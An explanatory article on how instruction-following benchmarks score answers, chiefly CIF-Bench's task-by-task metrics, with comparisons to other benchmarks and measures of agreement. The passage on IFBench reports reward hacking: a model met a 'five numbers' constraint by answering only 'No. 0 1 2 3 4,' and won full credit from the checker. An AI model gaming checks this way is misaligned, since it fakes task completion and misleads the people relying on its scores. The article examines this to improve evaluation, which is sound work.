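# Choosing metrics for instruction-following benchmarks: accuracy, F1, judge scores and semantic similarity

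## What does it mean to score an answer to an instruction?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. An instruction-following benchmark tests how well a model does what people ask of it. It consists of tasks stated in ordinary language and one or more rules, called metrics, for turning the model's replies into numbers. Developers use those numbers to compare versions of a model, and buyers use them to choose between products. Choosing a metric is the hard part because instructions ask for such different things, and a metric that works well for picking a label can be useless for writing a story.

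### The parts of a test item

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international measurement network, defines a test item as a single question or problem in an evaluation. In an instruction-following benchmark, an item usually has three stored parts. *CIF-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese benchmark of 150 tasks, lists them as the instruction, which tells the model what to do; the input, which is the text it works on; and the reference answer, which evaluators compare with the model's response. The model produces its response when an evaluator runs the test. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) writes the task as M(I, x) = y, meaning that model M, given instruction I and input x, should produce output y.

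That formula makes y look more settled than it often is. Li and colleagues describe the reference answer as only "potentially" the standard output, and Wang and colleagues store a list of acceptable outputs for each input. To see why they hedge, take one input, a hotel review:

"The room was spotless and the staff were kind, but the wifi failed every night."

A benchmark designer could attach four instructions to it.

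| Task | Instruction | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Say whether the review is positive or negative overall. | positive |
| Topics | List every topic the review mentions from these six: cleanliness, staff, internet, price, food, location. | cleanliness, staff, internet |
| Reply | Write a playful reply from the hotel. | none |
| Restatement | Restate the review in one plain sentence. | The room was clean and the staff were friendly, but the internet kept failing. |

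Even labeling the review "positive" is a judgment. It has two compliments and only one complaint, but a guest who had to work in the evenings might well call it negative. Whoever writes the reference answer chooses the label, and answers are then scored as if that label were a fact.

### From a response to a benchmark score

The evaluator sends the instruction and the input to the model and gets a response. If the response is wordy, a program or a person must first find the part that counts as the answer, a step called answer extraction. The metric then turns the answer into an item score, often a number between 0 and 1. The task score is the average of the item scores for one task, and the benchmark score is some combination of the task scores, usually an average.

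In the private part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, each task has 50 inputs and five differently worded versions of the instruction, so a model produces 250 responses per task. They average the 250 item scores into a task score, then take the unweighted average of the 150 task scores, so a single published number summarizes 37,500 responses.

Models often answer the same item differently on different runs, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to run several trials per item. Evaluators then also have to choose how to combine the trials into one score. Suppose a model tries the sentiment item five times and gets it right three times. The mean across trials is 0.6. A majority vote gives 1, and so does a rule that gives credit for any success in five attempts. The mean describes how the model usually behaves, while the any-success rule comes closer to measuring what it can do at its best.

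The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items that the model answers correctly. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that evaluators use accuracy both to report how well a model does on a fixed set of items and to judge how well it would do on the larger population of similar items. If a model labels 90 of 100 hotel reviews correctly, its accuracy on those 100 is exactly 90%, but that figure is only an estimate of its accuracy on hotel reviews in general and needs a margin of error.

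### Why one scoring rule cannot serve all four tasks

Suppose the designer tries exact match, which scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. This is close to ideal for sentiment, which has only two possible answers. It is too coarse for topics, since six topics allow 64 different sets, counting the empty one. A response of "cleanliness, staff" misses only the wifi and is clearly better than "price, food", but both score 0. "Internet, staff, cleanliness" is the right set in a different order, and it also scores 0 unless the program sorts the labels first. Exact match would fail nearly every good restatement, and it can't be used for the reply, which has no reference answer.

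Counting the words that an answer shares with the reference answer can reward wrong answers and penalize correct ones. The restatement "The room was clean and the staff were friendly, but the internet kept working" repeats thirteen of the reference answer's fourteen words but reverses the only complaint. "Kind people run this spotless hotel, yet its wifi died nightly" is correct but shares no words with the reference answer. Better measures of similarity exist, but even a perfect one would not help score the reply, because two excellent jokes about hotel wifi may have nothing else in common.

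A judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's answers, can rate responses to all four tasks from 1 to 10, which is much of its appeal. But a 7 has no clear meaning for an answer like "positive", which is either right or wrong. A simple comparison with the correct answer takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. A judge model can help to read a rambling response, but it should then return a verdict of right or wrong instead of a grade. Judge models also make mistakes, so using one where a comparison would do adds errors with no benefit.

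So the metric has to match the output requirement, the kind of answer the instruction asks for. Li and colleagues therefore choose metrics task by task. They use accuracy for single-label tasks like sentiment, F1 (which gives partial credit for a partly right set) for multi-label tasks like topics, a judge score for creative tasks like the reply, and a similarity metric for semantic-match tasks like the restatement.

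### Content, form and quality

A metric that fits the output requirement can still mix up three qualities of a response: whether its content is correct, whether it follows the form the instruction demanded (such as a single word or a list), and how well it is written.

If the sentiment instruction included "answer in one word", "The guest was happy overall" would have the right content but the wrong form, because it is too long. "Negative" would meet the length limit but give the wrong sentiment. A model's reply to the guest could also be well written but wrong in content, for example if it apologised in two charming, grammatical sentences for a broken lift that the guest never mentioned.

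Content and form are often confused in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes tests in which the model had to put a whole number between two answer tags. Some models wrote the entire sum there, such as 39 + 51 = 90, instead of just 90. A human reader would accept that answer, but a program that accepts only a bare number would mark it wrong. The study therefore tracked format failures separately so that they would not be mistaken for calculation errors.

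The damage can be large enough to change which model scores higher. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, tested models on 200 reasoning tasks, and on 167 of them a program looked for a line marked "ANSWER". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.800, while a two-billion-parameter model that Strozzi had trained on examples with such answer lines scored 0.825. When Strozzi had a judge model read the same responses, the order reversed, with Haiku rising to 0.985 and the small model to 0.915. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because although the judge was also an Anthropic model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave almost the same scores, 0.975 and 0.915. Haiku's lower score from the program was mostly due to the layout of its responses.

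Another remedy is to repair the form before scoring the content. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) asked models to return data from scientific papers under the heading "answers", but many used "result" or "data" instead. One nine-billion-parameter model broke the format in 65% of its outputs for single papers, while Gemma 4 never did. The researchers fixed what they could, using both a program and a language model, before computing F1. They found that how well a model kept to the format had no bearing on the quality of the data it extracted.

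Whether a benchmark should penalize bad form depends on who will use the answer. *FireBench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, is based on the premise that another program often reads the model's output, and a format error breaks that program even when the answer is factually correct. For example, if a hotel's booking system expects one word, even a thoughtful paragraph fails. In such cases, form should be scored, but separately from content.

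The opposite mistake is to score form alone, which is tempting because a short program can check it. NAAIMES warns that when evaluators decide to automate scoring, they are drawn towards whatever a machine can readily score. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) presents IFBench, a benchmark that adds separately checkable demands, called constraints, to ordinary requests. It acknowledges that the constraints can conflict with the request. One of its examples asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. It is hard to write a usable recipe under that rule, and a model can follow the rule perfectly by giving up on the recipe.

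In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found strong models doing much the same. On one IFBench request, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantial explanation that three judge models rated at 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the request also demanded exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program gave this full credit, and the judges gave it 2.00. The judges rated how well the response answered the request, which is mainly a matter of content, though the paper calls this rating "response quality".

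A benchmark that scores content and form separately can rank models differently on each. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 420 mathematics problems with constraints such as "use no commas" or "end with this exact phrase". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 67.6% of the problems but met every constraint on only 15.5%. Qwen3-14B solved slightly fewer, 64.3%, but met every constraint on 50.7%.

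Writing quality should be scored separately too. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had a judge model give up to 50 points for following the instruction and up to 50 for clarity, fluency and grammar, then added the two. The separate grades are more informative than the sum, because a total of 60 could belong to a fluent response that mostly fails to follow the instruction or to a clumsy one that follows it. The paper also told the judge not to penalise outright refusals, so a model could earn a good score by declining politely. NAAIMES sensibly advises identifying the components of whatever one is measuring and measuring them separately where possible.

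### Two measures of agreement

Most of these metrics stand in for a careful human reader, so a designer has to check how closely their scores track human scores. Common measures are Cohen's kappa for verdicts such as pass and fail, and rank correlation for graded scores.

The obvious way to compare two graders is to count how often they give the same verdict. But two graders who hand out verdicts at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

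κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so the observed agreement is 0.85. One doctor calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, for a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69, which means the doctors achieved 69% of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues get 0.70 and 0.68 with two other definitions of chance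 agreement, so it is worth checking which definition a study used.

Kappa can fall far below raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge model grade 20 playful hotel replies. The person fails one reply, the judge model fails two others, and both pass the other 17. Raw agreement is again 0.85, but with pass rates of 95% and 90%, chance agreement is 0.86 and kappa is about −0.07. Raw agreement doesn't show that the two never agreed on a bad reply. Strozzi's comparison of two judge models shows a much milder form of this effect. The models agreed on at least 93.25% of responses in every comparison, but kappa went as low as 0.754 because most responses passed. When nearly everything passes, a low kappa may also mean that the sample had too few bad answers to show whether the graders can spot one.

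Rank correlation compares two orderings. Suppose human graders rank five models by their hotel replies as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a judge model's scores put the same models at 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's version starts from the difference d between the two ranks of each model. With n models and no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The differences here are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's τ is based on pairs of models instead, and five models form ten pairs. The humans and the judge ordered eight pairs the same way and two the opposite way, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both measures run from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones, but they can differ on the same data, as they do here, so a ρ in one study is not comparable with a τ in another.

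Neither measure depends on the level of the scores. A judge model that rated every reply two points too high would still have a rank correlation of 1 with the human graders. That error does no harm if the hotel only wants to pick the best of the five models, but it matters a good deal if the hotel wants to know whether any of them is good enough to write to its guests.

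## How can a benchmark pair each kind of task with its own metric?

CIF-Bench is the fullest example of choosing each task's metric by the kind of output the task requires. When Li and colleagues published it in 2024, other Chinese benchmarks had begun recasting tasks as multiple-choice questions. That format makes scoring easy, because a program can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, but it can't test the poems a model writes. Li and colleagues argued for scoring the model's written text instead.

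They adapted 113 of their 150 tasks from existing datasets and devised the other 37, with an emphasis on creative writing, traditional Chinese and role-playing games. Each task has 50 private inputs, each with five wordings of the instruction, and 50 public inputs with one wording, for a total of 45,000 instances. They tested 28 models on the private inputs. Baichuan2-13B-Chat scored highest, with 0.529 out of 1, followed by Qwen-72B-Chat with 0.519. The models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the ranking is outdated, but the scores are still useful for studying the metrics behind them.

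### The four types

Li and colleagues read through the task instructions and sorted the output requirements into four types.

| Type | What the task requires | Metric | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label | One label from two or more classes | Accuracy | GPT-4 |
| Multi-label | One label from two or more classes (as printed) | F1 | GPT-4 |
| Creative | A text for which no absolute standard exists | Judge score | GPT-4 |
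| Semantic-match | A text whose meaning can be compared with the reference answer | Similarity metric | BLEURT |

The multi-label definition repeats the single-label one word for word. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the multi-label type has its own name and metric, but the same wording appears on the project's website. Taken literally, the definition would make F1 redundant. When a model gives exactly one label and exactly one is right, precision and recall are both 1 or both 0, so F1 on that item equals accuracy. F1 only adds information when the answer can contain several labels. Even with the error corrected, readers would still need to know which version of F1 the researchers used.

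For creative tasks, GPT-4 rates a response's creativity, its fluency, how well it follows the instruction, and GPT-4's own confidence. Li and colleagues give no formula for combining these ratings into one score. Confidence is an odd thing to include, since a judge can be very sure that a poem is bad. If they averaged it with the other ratings, that certainty would have raised the poem's score.

Semantic-match tasks are "the remaining tasks" that can be scored by comparing meaning. The benchmark scores them with BLEURT, a small trained model that rates how close two texts are. A type defined this way is convenient for the designer, but it tends to collect tasks that don't fit anywhere else.

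### Who computes accuracy and F1?

To measure accuracy, CIF-Bench gives GPT-4 (gpt-4-turbo-preview) the instruction, the input, the reference answer and the response, and asks it to assess the response. Li and colleagues explain that models phrase their answers in many ways or embed them in reasoning, and that nobody could write rules by hand to extract the answers for so many tasks.

This is a reasonable solution, but the reported accuracy then combines the model's mistakes with the judge's. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 reviews correctly. If GPT-4 wrongly rejects 3 of the correct answers and wrongly accepts 8 of the 40 incorrect ones, the reported accuracy is 65%. The judge's errors may also differ between models, because a rambling response is harder to read than a single word.

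F1 requires more work from the judge, which has to find every label in the response. A designer can have the judge list those labels and a program calculate F1 from them, or have the judge give the score itself. The list is safer because a person can check it against the response.

GPT-4 had also helped build the benchmark. Specialists had it rate each sample, deleted any that scored below 6 out of 10, and then checked the rest by hand. This probably removed many bad reference answers, but it may also have removed good ones that GPT-4 failed to understand. In that case, the remaining items would be unusually easy for GPT-4 to judge. Li and colleagues do not test for this.

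Repeating the scoring requires the prompt for each task. Li and colleagues refer readers to supplementary files for the prompts, but the to-do list in their code repository still had "Evaluation code and prompts" unticked about two years after release. The paper names all the tasks but does not give the metric for each one.

### From item scores to a model's score

Li and colleagues write the task score of model m on task t as:

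S(m, t) = (1/|D|) × Σ over inputs d of [ (1/|I|) × Σ over wordings i of s(i, d) ]

D is the set of inputs for the task, I is the set of instruction wordings, and s(i, d) is the item score, between 0 and 1, for wording i and input d.

In a sentiment task with two reviews, a model might label one correctly under all five wordings, for an average of 1, and the other under two of the five, for an average of 0.4. Its task score is then 0.7. With a single wording, the score would have been either 1 or 0.5, depending on which wording the designer chose.

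Li and colleagues report that using five wordings instead of one reduced the variance of task scores for all 28 models. Some of that reduction is expected, since an average of five noisy scores varies less than a single noisy score. There is still a good case for using several wordings, because *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares benchmarks of complex instructions, also concludes that performance is highly sensitive to how a prompt is structured and phrased. But the average hides this sensitivity, which a developer would want to know about. A model that always succeeds under three wordings and always fails under the other two scores 0.6, and so does a model that gets 60% of answers right under every wording.

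### Sorting ten of the tasks

The following types are inferred from the names of ten CIF-Bench tasks, and the instructions themselves could change some of them.

| Task | Likely type | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Single-label | Little |
| Chinese humor categorization | Multi-label | Little |
| Poem generation | Creative | Little |
| Paraphrasing | Semantic-match | Little |
| Keyword tagging | Multi-label | The list of labels may be open |
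| Sentence ordering | None | The order is the answer |
| English translation | Semantic-match | Language matters as well as meaning |
| Text to code | None | The program has to work |
| Title generation | Creative or semantic-match | Depends on the title's purpose |
| Intimacy score prediction | None | A near miss is better than a wild guess |

Keyword tagging is a multi-label task if the instruction supplies the list of permitted keywords. If the model can choose any words, F1 is harsh because it counts synonyms as errors. Suppose the reference answer for the hotel review is "room, staff, wifi" and the model answers "room, staff, internet". Two of the three keywords match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, though a human reader would give the answer full marks. A judge model could match the synonyms before a program computes F1.

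Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs, suits sentence ordering better than any of the four metrics. Suppose the correct order of five shuffled sentences is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. One model answers 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 and another answers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Kendall's τ is 0.8 for the first answer, which swaps only the last two sentences, and −1 for the second, which reverses the whole order. Accuracy gives both answers 0, and F1 gives both 1 because each contains all the right numbers. A similarity metric would compare texts made of identical sentences, and a judge asked about creativity would not help.

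Translation needs a semantic-match metric, since the meaning is fixed and the wording is free, but it also needs a check that the output is in the requested language. One CIF-Bench task asks for a translation into ancient Chinese, and a metric that measured only meaning would give full marks to a model that copied the modern text. The metric also has to work in the target language, so a designer should check it separately in each of the benchmark's languages, which include Tamil, Gujarati and Bengali.

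Similarity to a reference answer is a poor measure of whether code works. A single wrong minus sign can break a program that otherwise matches the reference, while a program with a completely different design may work perfectly. The best check is to run the code on test inputs. The share of programs that pass is an accuracy score that doesn't depend on a judge reading the code. Tasks that ask the model to explain code, however, fit the semantic-match type fairly well.

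The right metric for titles depends on what the instruction asks for, so the task name alone isn't enough to choose one. If a hotel manager wants titles that help staff file reviews, they must state the main points, so it makes sense to compare them with a reference such as "Clean hotel, unreliable internet". If the titles are for a magazine, "Spotless Room, Hopeless Wifi" is probably better, and a judge model should grade it for wit as well as accuracy.

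In intimacy score prediction, the model predicts a number. If the reference score is 0.60, accuracy counts predictions of 0.61 and 0.05 as equally wrong. The average distance between the predicted and reference scores is a better metric, and a simple program can compute it.

Some instructions belong to more than one type. CIF-Bench has a task called "rhyme aligned generation", which presumably asks for a text that is both creative and rhymed. A judge can grade the writing, but whether the lines rhyme is a separate question with a definite answer. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later Chinese benchmark, breaks each instruction into checkpoints that a language model assesses one by one.

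### How well did the scores match human judgement?

Li and colleagues asked three experts in language processing to assess responses from three of the models on 153 questions. The experts gave each response a yes-or-no verdict on its quality and a grade on a five-point scale. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.3729, which Li and colleagues describe as "substantially reliable". They also report 0.50 for the verdicts and 0.25 for the grades. These appear to be kappas too, because their unrounded values average exactly 0.3729.

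"Substantially reliable" is too generous. A kappa of 0.37 means that the experts achieved only 37% of the agreement available beyond chance. Strozzi's two judge models never fell below 0.754, though on reasoning questions with clearer answers. If the experts said yes half the time and used all five grades equally often, the two separate figures would mean that they agreed on about 75% of the yes-or-no verdicts and gave the same grade only 40% of the time. An ordinary kappa treats grades of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, so the experts may have been closer than this suggests. Li and colleagues cite a work on weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses. If they used that version, the 0.25 for grades is more worrying.

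The benchmark's scores also correlated only modestly with the human assessments (Spearman's ρ = 0.40). If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, the benchmark and the experts would put two responses in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models "can be relied upon", though it doesn't prove that the metrics are bad, because even a perfect metric would correlate poorly with noisy human scores. The check also pools all the metrics, and with 153 questions spread over four types, it has little power to show whether, say, GPT-4's F1 scores are sound while BLEURT's are not.

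Li and colleagues also defend their scoring by pointing out that their public results agree with those of established leaderboards. Ten of their models also have scores from OpenCompass, an English-Chinese leaderboard, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.84 on the public data but only 0.32 on the private half. They suspect that the models had seen some of the public data in training, which could inflate scores on several leaderboards at once. When they switched to private inputs while keeping a single wording, 25 of the 28 models did worse. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the metrics work.

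### Are the models better at role-playing than at translation?

Li and colleagues also sort the tasks by subject into 20 categories and report an average score for each. On the private half, role-playing scores run from 0.60 to 0.76 and translation scores from 0.13 to 0.31. These two sets of scores are not on the same scale, so they can't be compared directly. The lowest role-playing score is about twice the highest translation score, even though it belongs to CPM-Bee-10B, which came last overall with 0.244.

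Part of the gap may be real, since Li and colleagues attribute the low translation scores to a shortage of training texts that pair Chinese with other languages. But a judge most likely graded the role-playing, while BLEURT most likely scored the translations. Judges may give a fluent but mediocre performance a fairly good grade, and BLEURT may give a good translation a low score if the wording differs from the reference answer. The published scores can't separate these effects, but a designer could do so by scoring professional translations and deliberately poor role-playing with the same metrics. If the professional translations scored 0.35, then 0.31 would be an excellent result, and if the poor role-playing scored 0.55, then 0.60 would be a bad one.

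The categories complicate the comparison. The average task belongs to two of them, so a single category can mix several metrics. Role-playing contains only two tasks, so one unusual task could shift its average.

Within a category, every model faces the same tasks and metrics, so differences in metric scale can't explain surprising results there. Aquilachat-7B ranked 24th of 28 overall and last in classification, grammar and sentiment, yet it came first in both summarization and translation. It led the next best model by only 0.306 to 0.304 in translation, but by 0.527 to 0.351 in summarization.

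One possible explanation is that the metric favors a certain style of response. Li and colleagues note that models lost marks in summarization by adding unrequested explanations, which made their responses less similar to the reference answer. A model that wrote short, bare answers would avoid this penalty, and so might one that copied sentences from the input. A weak model could therefore get a good similarity score by doing either.

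Style alone does not explain the result, though, because the same advantage should then appear on the public half. Aquilachat-7B scored 0.607 in summarization there, tying for 17th, and 27 of the 28 models scored between 0.53 and 0.64. On the private half, 26 models scored 0.21 to 0.35 lower than on the public half, while Aquilachat-7B scored only 0.08 lower. Models may have memorized public reference answers, which would raise their public similarity scores, but it is unclear why Aquilachat-7B's score should have dropped so much less without them. The additional wordings could also have led other models to misread the task or give long explanations. Comparing the private summarization scores by wording would test that idea, and reading a few dozen of Aquilachat-7B's summaries would show whether it was summarizing at all.

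## What other ways of matching metrics to tasks have designers tried?

CIF-Bench's designers sorted their tasks into types and gave each type a metric. Other designers have used one metric for everything, rewritten the tasks to suit the metric, let each task's author choose its metric, or had judge models score all the open-ended tasks.

### One overlap metric for every task

Super-NaturalInstructions contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. For testing, Wang and colleagues set aside 154 tasks, ranging from word analogies to grammar correction, and reported all the results in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference answer share in the same order. They chose it because the tasks were varied and the models answered in free text. A program can score all 15,310 test items at almost no cost, and rescoring the same responses gives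 the same numbers.

To defend the choice, Wang and colleagues plotted ROUGE-L against accuracy for several models on task types that people usually treat as classification. The Pearson correlation was 0.970, where 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line. They concluded that ROUGE-L is a good proxy for accuracy on such tasks.

This is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy and ROUGE-L are almost the same when labels are short. If the reference answer is "positive", both give 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative". They differ when labels have words in common. Suppose the labels for the hotel review were "mostly positive" and "mostly negative". The wrong label would get a ROUGE-L of 0.5 because both labels contain "mostly", and a model that guessed at random would have an average ROUGE-L of 0.75 but an accuracy of 0.5.

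A correlation can stay high despite this kind of inflation, so ROUGE-L may rank models correctly even when its absolute scores are misleading. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a trivial baseline that copies the output of a random example from the prompt. It scored 28.5 out of 100 on the English tasks and 50.3 on the tasks in other languages, while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 45.0 and 51.3. GPT-3 therefore beat blind copying by 16.5 points in English but by only 1.0 in other languages, even though its raw score was higher in the other languages.

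The plot also leaves out the tasks for which the argument matters most. On classification tasks, a designer could report accuracy, which is just as easy to compute. It is harder to tell whether ROUGE-L works for tasks such as rewriting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare it with each task's own metric. They did ask crowdworkers to compare models' answers with the reference answers on ten items from each of 60 English tasks. Across several methods, the share of answers that workers rated at least as good as the reference had a correlation of 0.998 with ROUGE-L.

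That is good evidence that ROUGE-L ranks quite different methods correctly overall. But each point in the comparison is an average over many tasks, so the metric could fail badly on one kind of task without changing the overall pattern. Rewriting and error correction are likely cases because, as Wang and colleagues note, a model can score well on them by copying the input. If a 20-word sentence has one wrong word, a model that returns it unchanged scores 0.95. They also note that their tasks are skewed towards short responses, where overlap is most reliable.

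In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list exact match as the metric for categories such as word analogy and ROUGE-L for others such as keyword tagging. They could have reported the two groups separately without extra work. Instead, they used ROUGE-L throughout, which gave them a single overall score but did not make the tasks more comparable.

### Turning every task into multiple choice

A designer can also keep accuracy as the metric and change the tasks. If every item offers a few options and the model picks one, scoring is easy and objective, and a score of 70% always means that the model answered 70% of the items correctly. The chance level is also known, which would have cleared up the confusion over GPT-3.

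CIF-Bench's designers rejected this format because it can't test a model's writing. A benchmark could show a model four replies to the hotel guest and ask which is the most playful, but the model could choose correctly without being able to write a playful reply itself. The format also excludes most of the instructions worth testing, such as a word limit or a request for a particular tone.

For questions with one right answer, the loss is easier to overlook. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured it in two ways in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it was right 83% of the time. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge with four options, it reached 39%, against 25% for guessing. On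 MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it reached 41%, against 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo generated the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have been easy to tell from the right ones by style alone.

These figures show that shortcuts exist, but they don't establish whether models use them when they can read the question. The second experiment comes closer to measuring how much shortcuts distort results. Chandak and colleagues compared multiple choice with a method they call answer matching. The tested model sees only the question and answers in its own words. A second model then gets the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the response matches the reference. GPT-4 did much the same kind of matching on CIF-Bench's single-label tasks.

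They tried both methods, and some variants, on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

| Scoring method | Agreement with the checking program (π) |
|---|---|
| Pick the option the model finds likeliest as a continuation | 0.07 |
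| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judge each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, matching to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3, matching to the reference | 0.98 |

In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors gave the model credit for problems that it got wrong when it had to produce the answer itself. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but a π of 0.43 means that this method often credited the model on the wrong problems. A metric can therefore give a plausible average while scoring individual items incorrectly.

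The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matching model and the checking program grade the same response, so they can disagree only if one of them makes a mistake. In multiple choice, the tested model gets a different prompt and writes a different response, which can itself change whether it succeeds on a given problem. Some of the gap between 0.26 and 0.97 therefore comes from the change in responses rather than from scoring errors. The practical conclusion is still the same for someone who wants to know how a model performs without answer options.

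DeepSeek v3's two results are a cleaner comparison because the same model judged the same responses with and without the reference answer. If a benchmark stores a reference answer for a question of this kind, the judge's prompt should include it.

Chandak and colleagues also graded responses by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Rankings also changed when models had to write their own answers. Several models tuned for chat, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20% across models, and the best reached 60%. A benchmark that seems too easy as multiple choice may still be useful without the options.

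Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in a test of 17 models. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options because they often solved the problem first, then tried again or went through the options one by one if their answer was not listed. Grading the finished answers added little to the cost.

But answer matching needs questions with a single right answer, and many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these is a mammal?", don't have one without the options. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, which cut their datasets by more than half and tilted them towards science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once. They do not recommend the method for translation, summarization or coding.

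### Letting each task's author choose

The person who writes a task usually knows best what a right answer looks like. Large collections have made it practical to use that knowledge, because many contributors can each supply a task in a common format. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of 204 tasks, is an early example. MEGA-Bench later modeled its process for submitting and reviewing tasks on BIG-bench's, and its task authors also specify the metrics.

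HELM, a testing framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), appeared the same year with a different emphasis. According to *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), the original plan was to test every available model on a broad set of uses, measuring not only accuracy but also calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

HELM's more recent test suites largely take each task's main metric from the benchmark that the task came from. Its suite for very long inputs, which Stanford CRFM (2025) published in September 2025, has five tasks and four metrics. Two question-answering tasks use a string match, a multiple-choice task about a novel uses exact match, and a novel-summary task uses ROUGE-L. The fifth task requires the model to find an earlier passage in a long conversation and repeat it with a random string of characters in front. A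 response without the string gets 0, even if it repeats the passage perfectly. Otherwise, a program scores how closely the response matches the reference text. This is a good way to combine form and content when the form is essential.

The suite's overall score is the plain mean of the five results, which is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 came first with 0.588, a mean of scores that include 0.97 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.174 for the summaries. Summary scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.176 across models, so the best summarizer gained only about 0.013 in the overall mean over the worst. On one of the question-answering tasks, the equivalent advantage was 0.07. Summarization therefore had little effect on the ranking, although nobody had intended it to matter less.

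HELM also shows that a benchmark needs maintenance. It stopped adding features and new leaderboard results on June 1, 2026, and its maintainers warn in the *Maintenance Mode Policy* that tests which rely on outside services may break. Judge scores carry this risk because a judge model can disappear when its owner retires it, while a string match will still work in ten years. Stored responses are a partial safeguard. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) compared 156 models on 23 datasets using only responses that HELM and similar projects had already collected, and scored each dataset with a metric suited to it, such as exact match or F1.

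*MEGA-BENCH* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) went much further in having task writers choose the metrics. Sixteen expert annotators wrote its 505 tasks, which combine text with images or video. They had to document which metric each task should use, and the team wrote the code for any metric that did not yet exist. The benchmark has 45 metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

A program scores 440 of the tasks, for example by comparing a number, running code on test cases or checking that a poem has the required format. The other 65 are open-ended. GPT-4o grades these from 1 to 10 by comparing the response with a reference answer, using criteria written for each task. Matching the scoring method to each task solves the problem of tasks like sentence ordering and number prediction, which fit none of CIF-Bench's four types.

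With so many metrics, some will contain bugs. To find them, Chen and colleagues built a dummy model that always returns the reference answer and required it to score exactly 1.0 on the 440 program-scored tasks. The test takes little effort and catches basic faults, such as a program that fails to find the answer in a correctly formatted response.

A dummy model that returns the reference answers catches only some faulty metrics. A metric that gave 1.0 to every response would pass. A metric for the hotel topics that wrongly required the order "cleanliness, staff, internet" would also pass, because the dummy always returns the labels in that order. A designer could add a second dummy that returns the reference answer to a different item, which should score close to chance. A third could return correct answers in a different form.

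Chen and colleagues also ran three commercial models on every task, which could reveal some of these faults. They looked closely at tasks with average scores near 0 or 1. If strong models all fail, the task may be hard, or its reference answer or instruction may be wrong. They removed tasks with a wrong answer or instruction and asked annotators to make trivial tasks harder.

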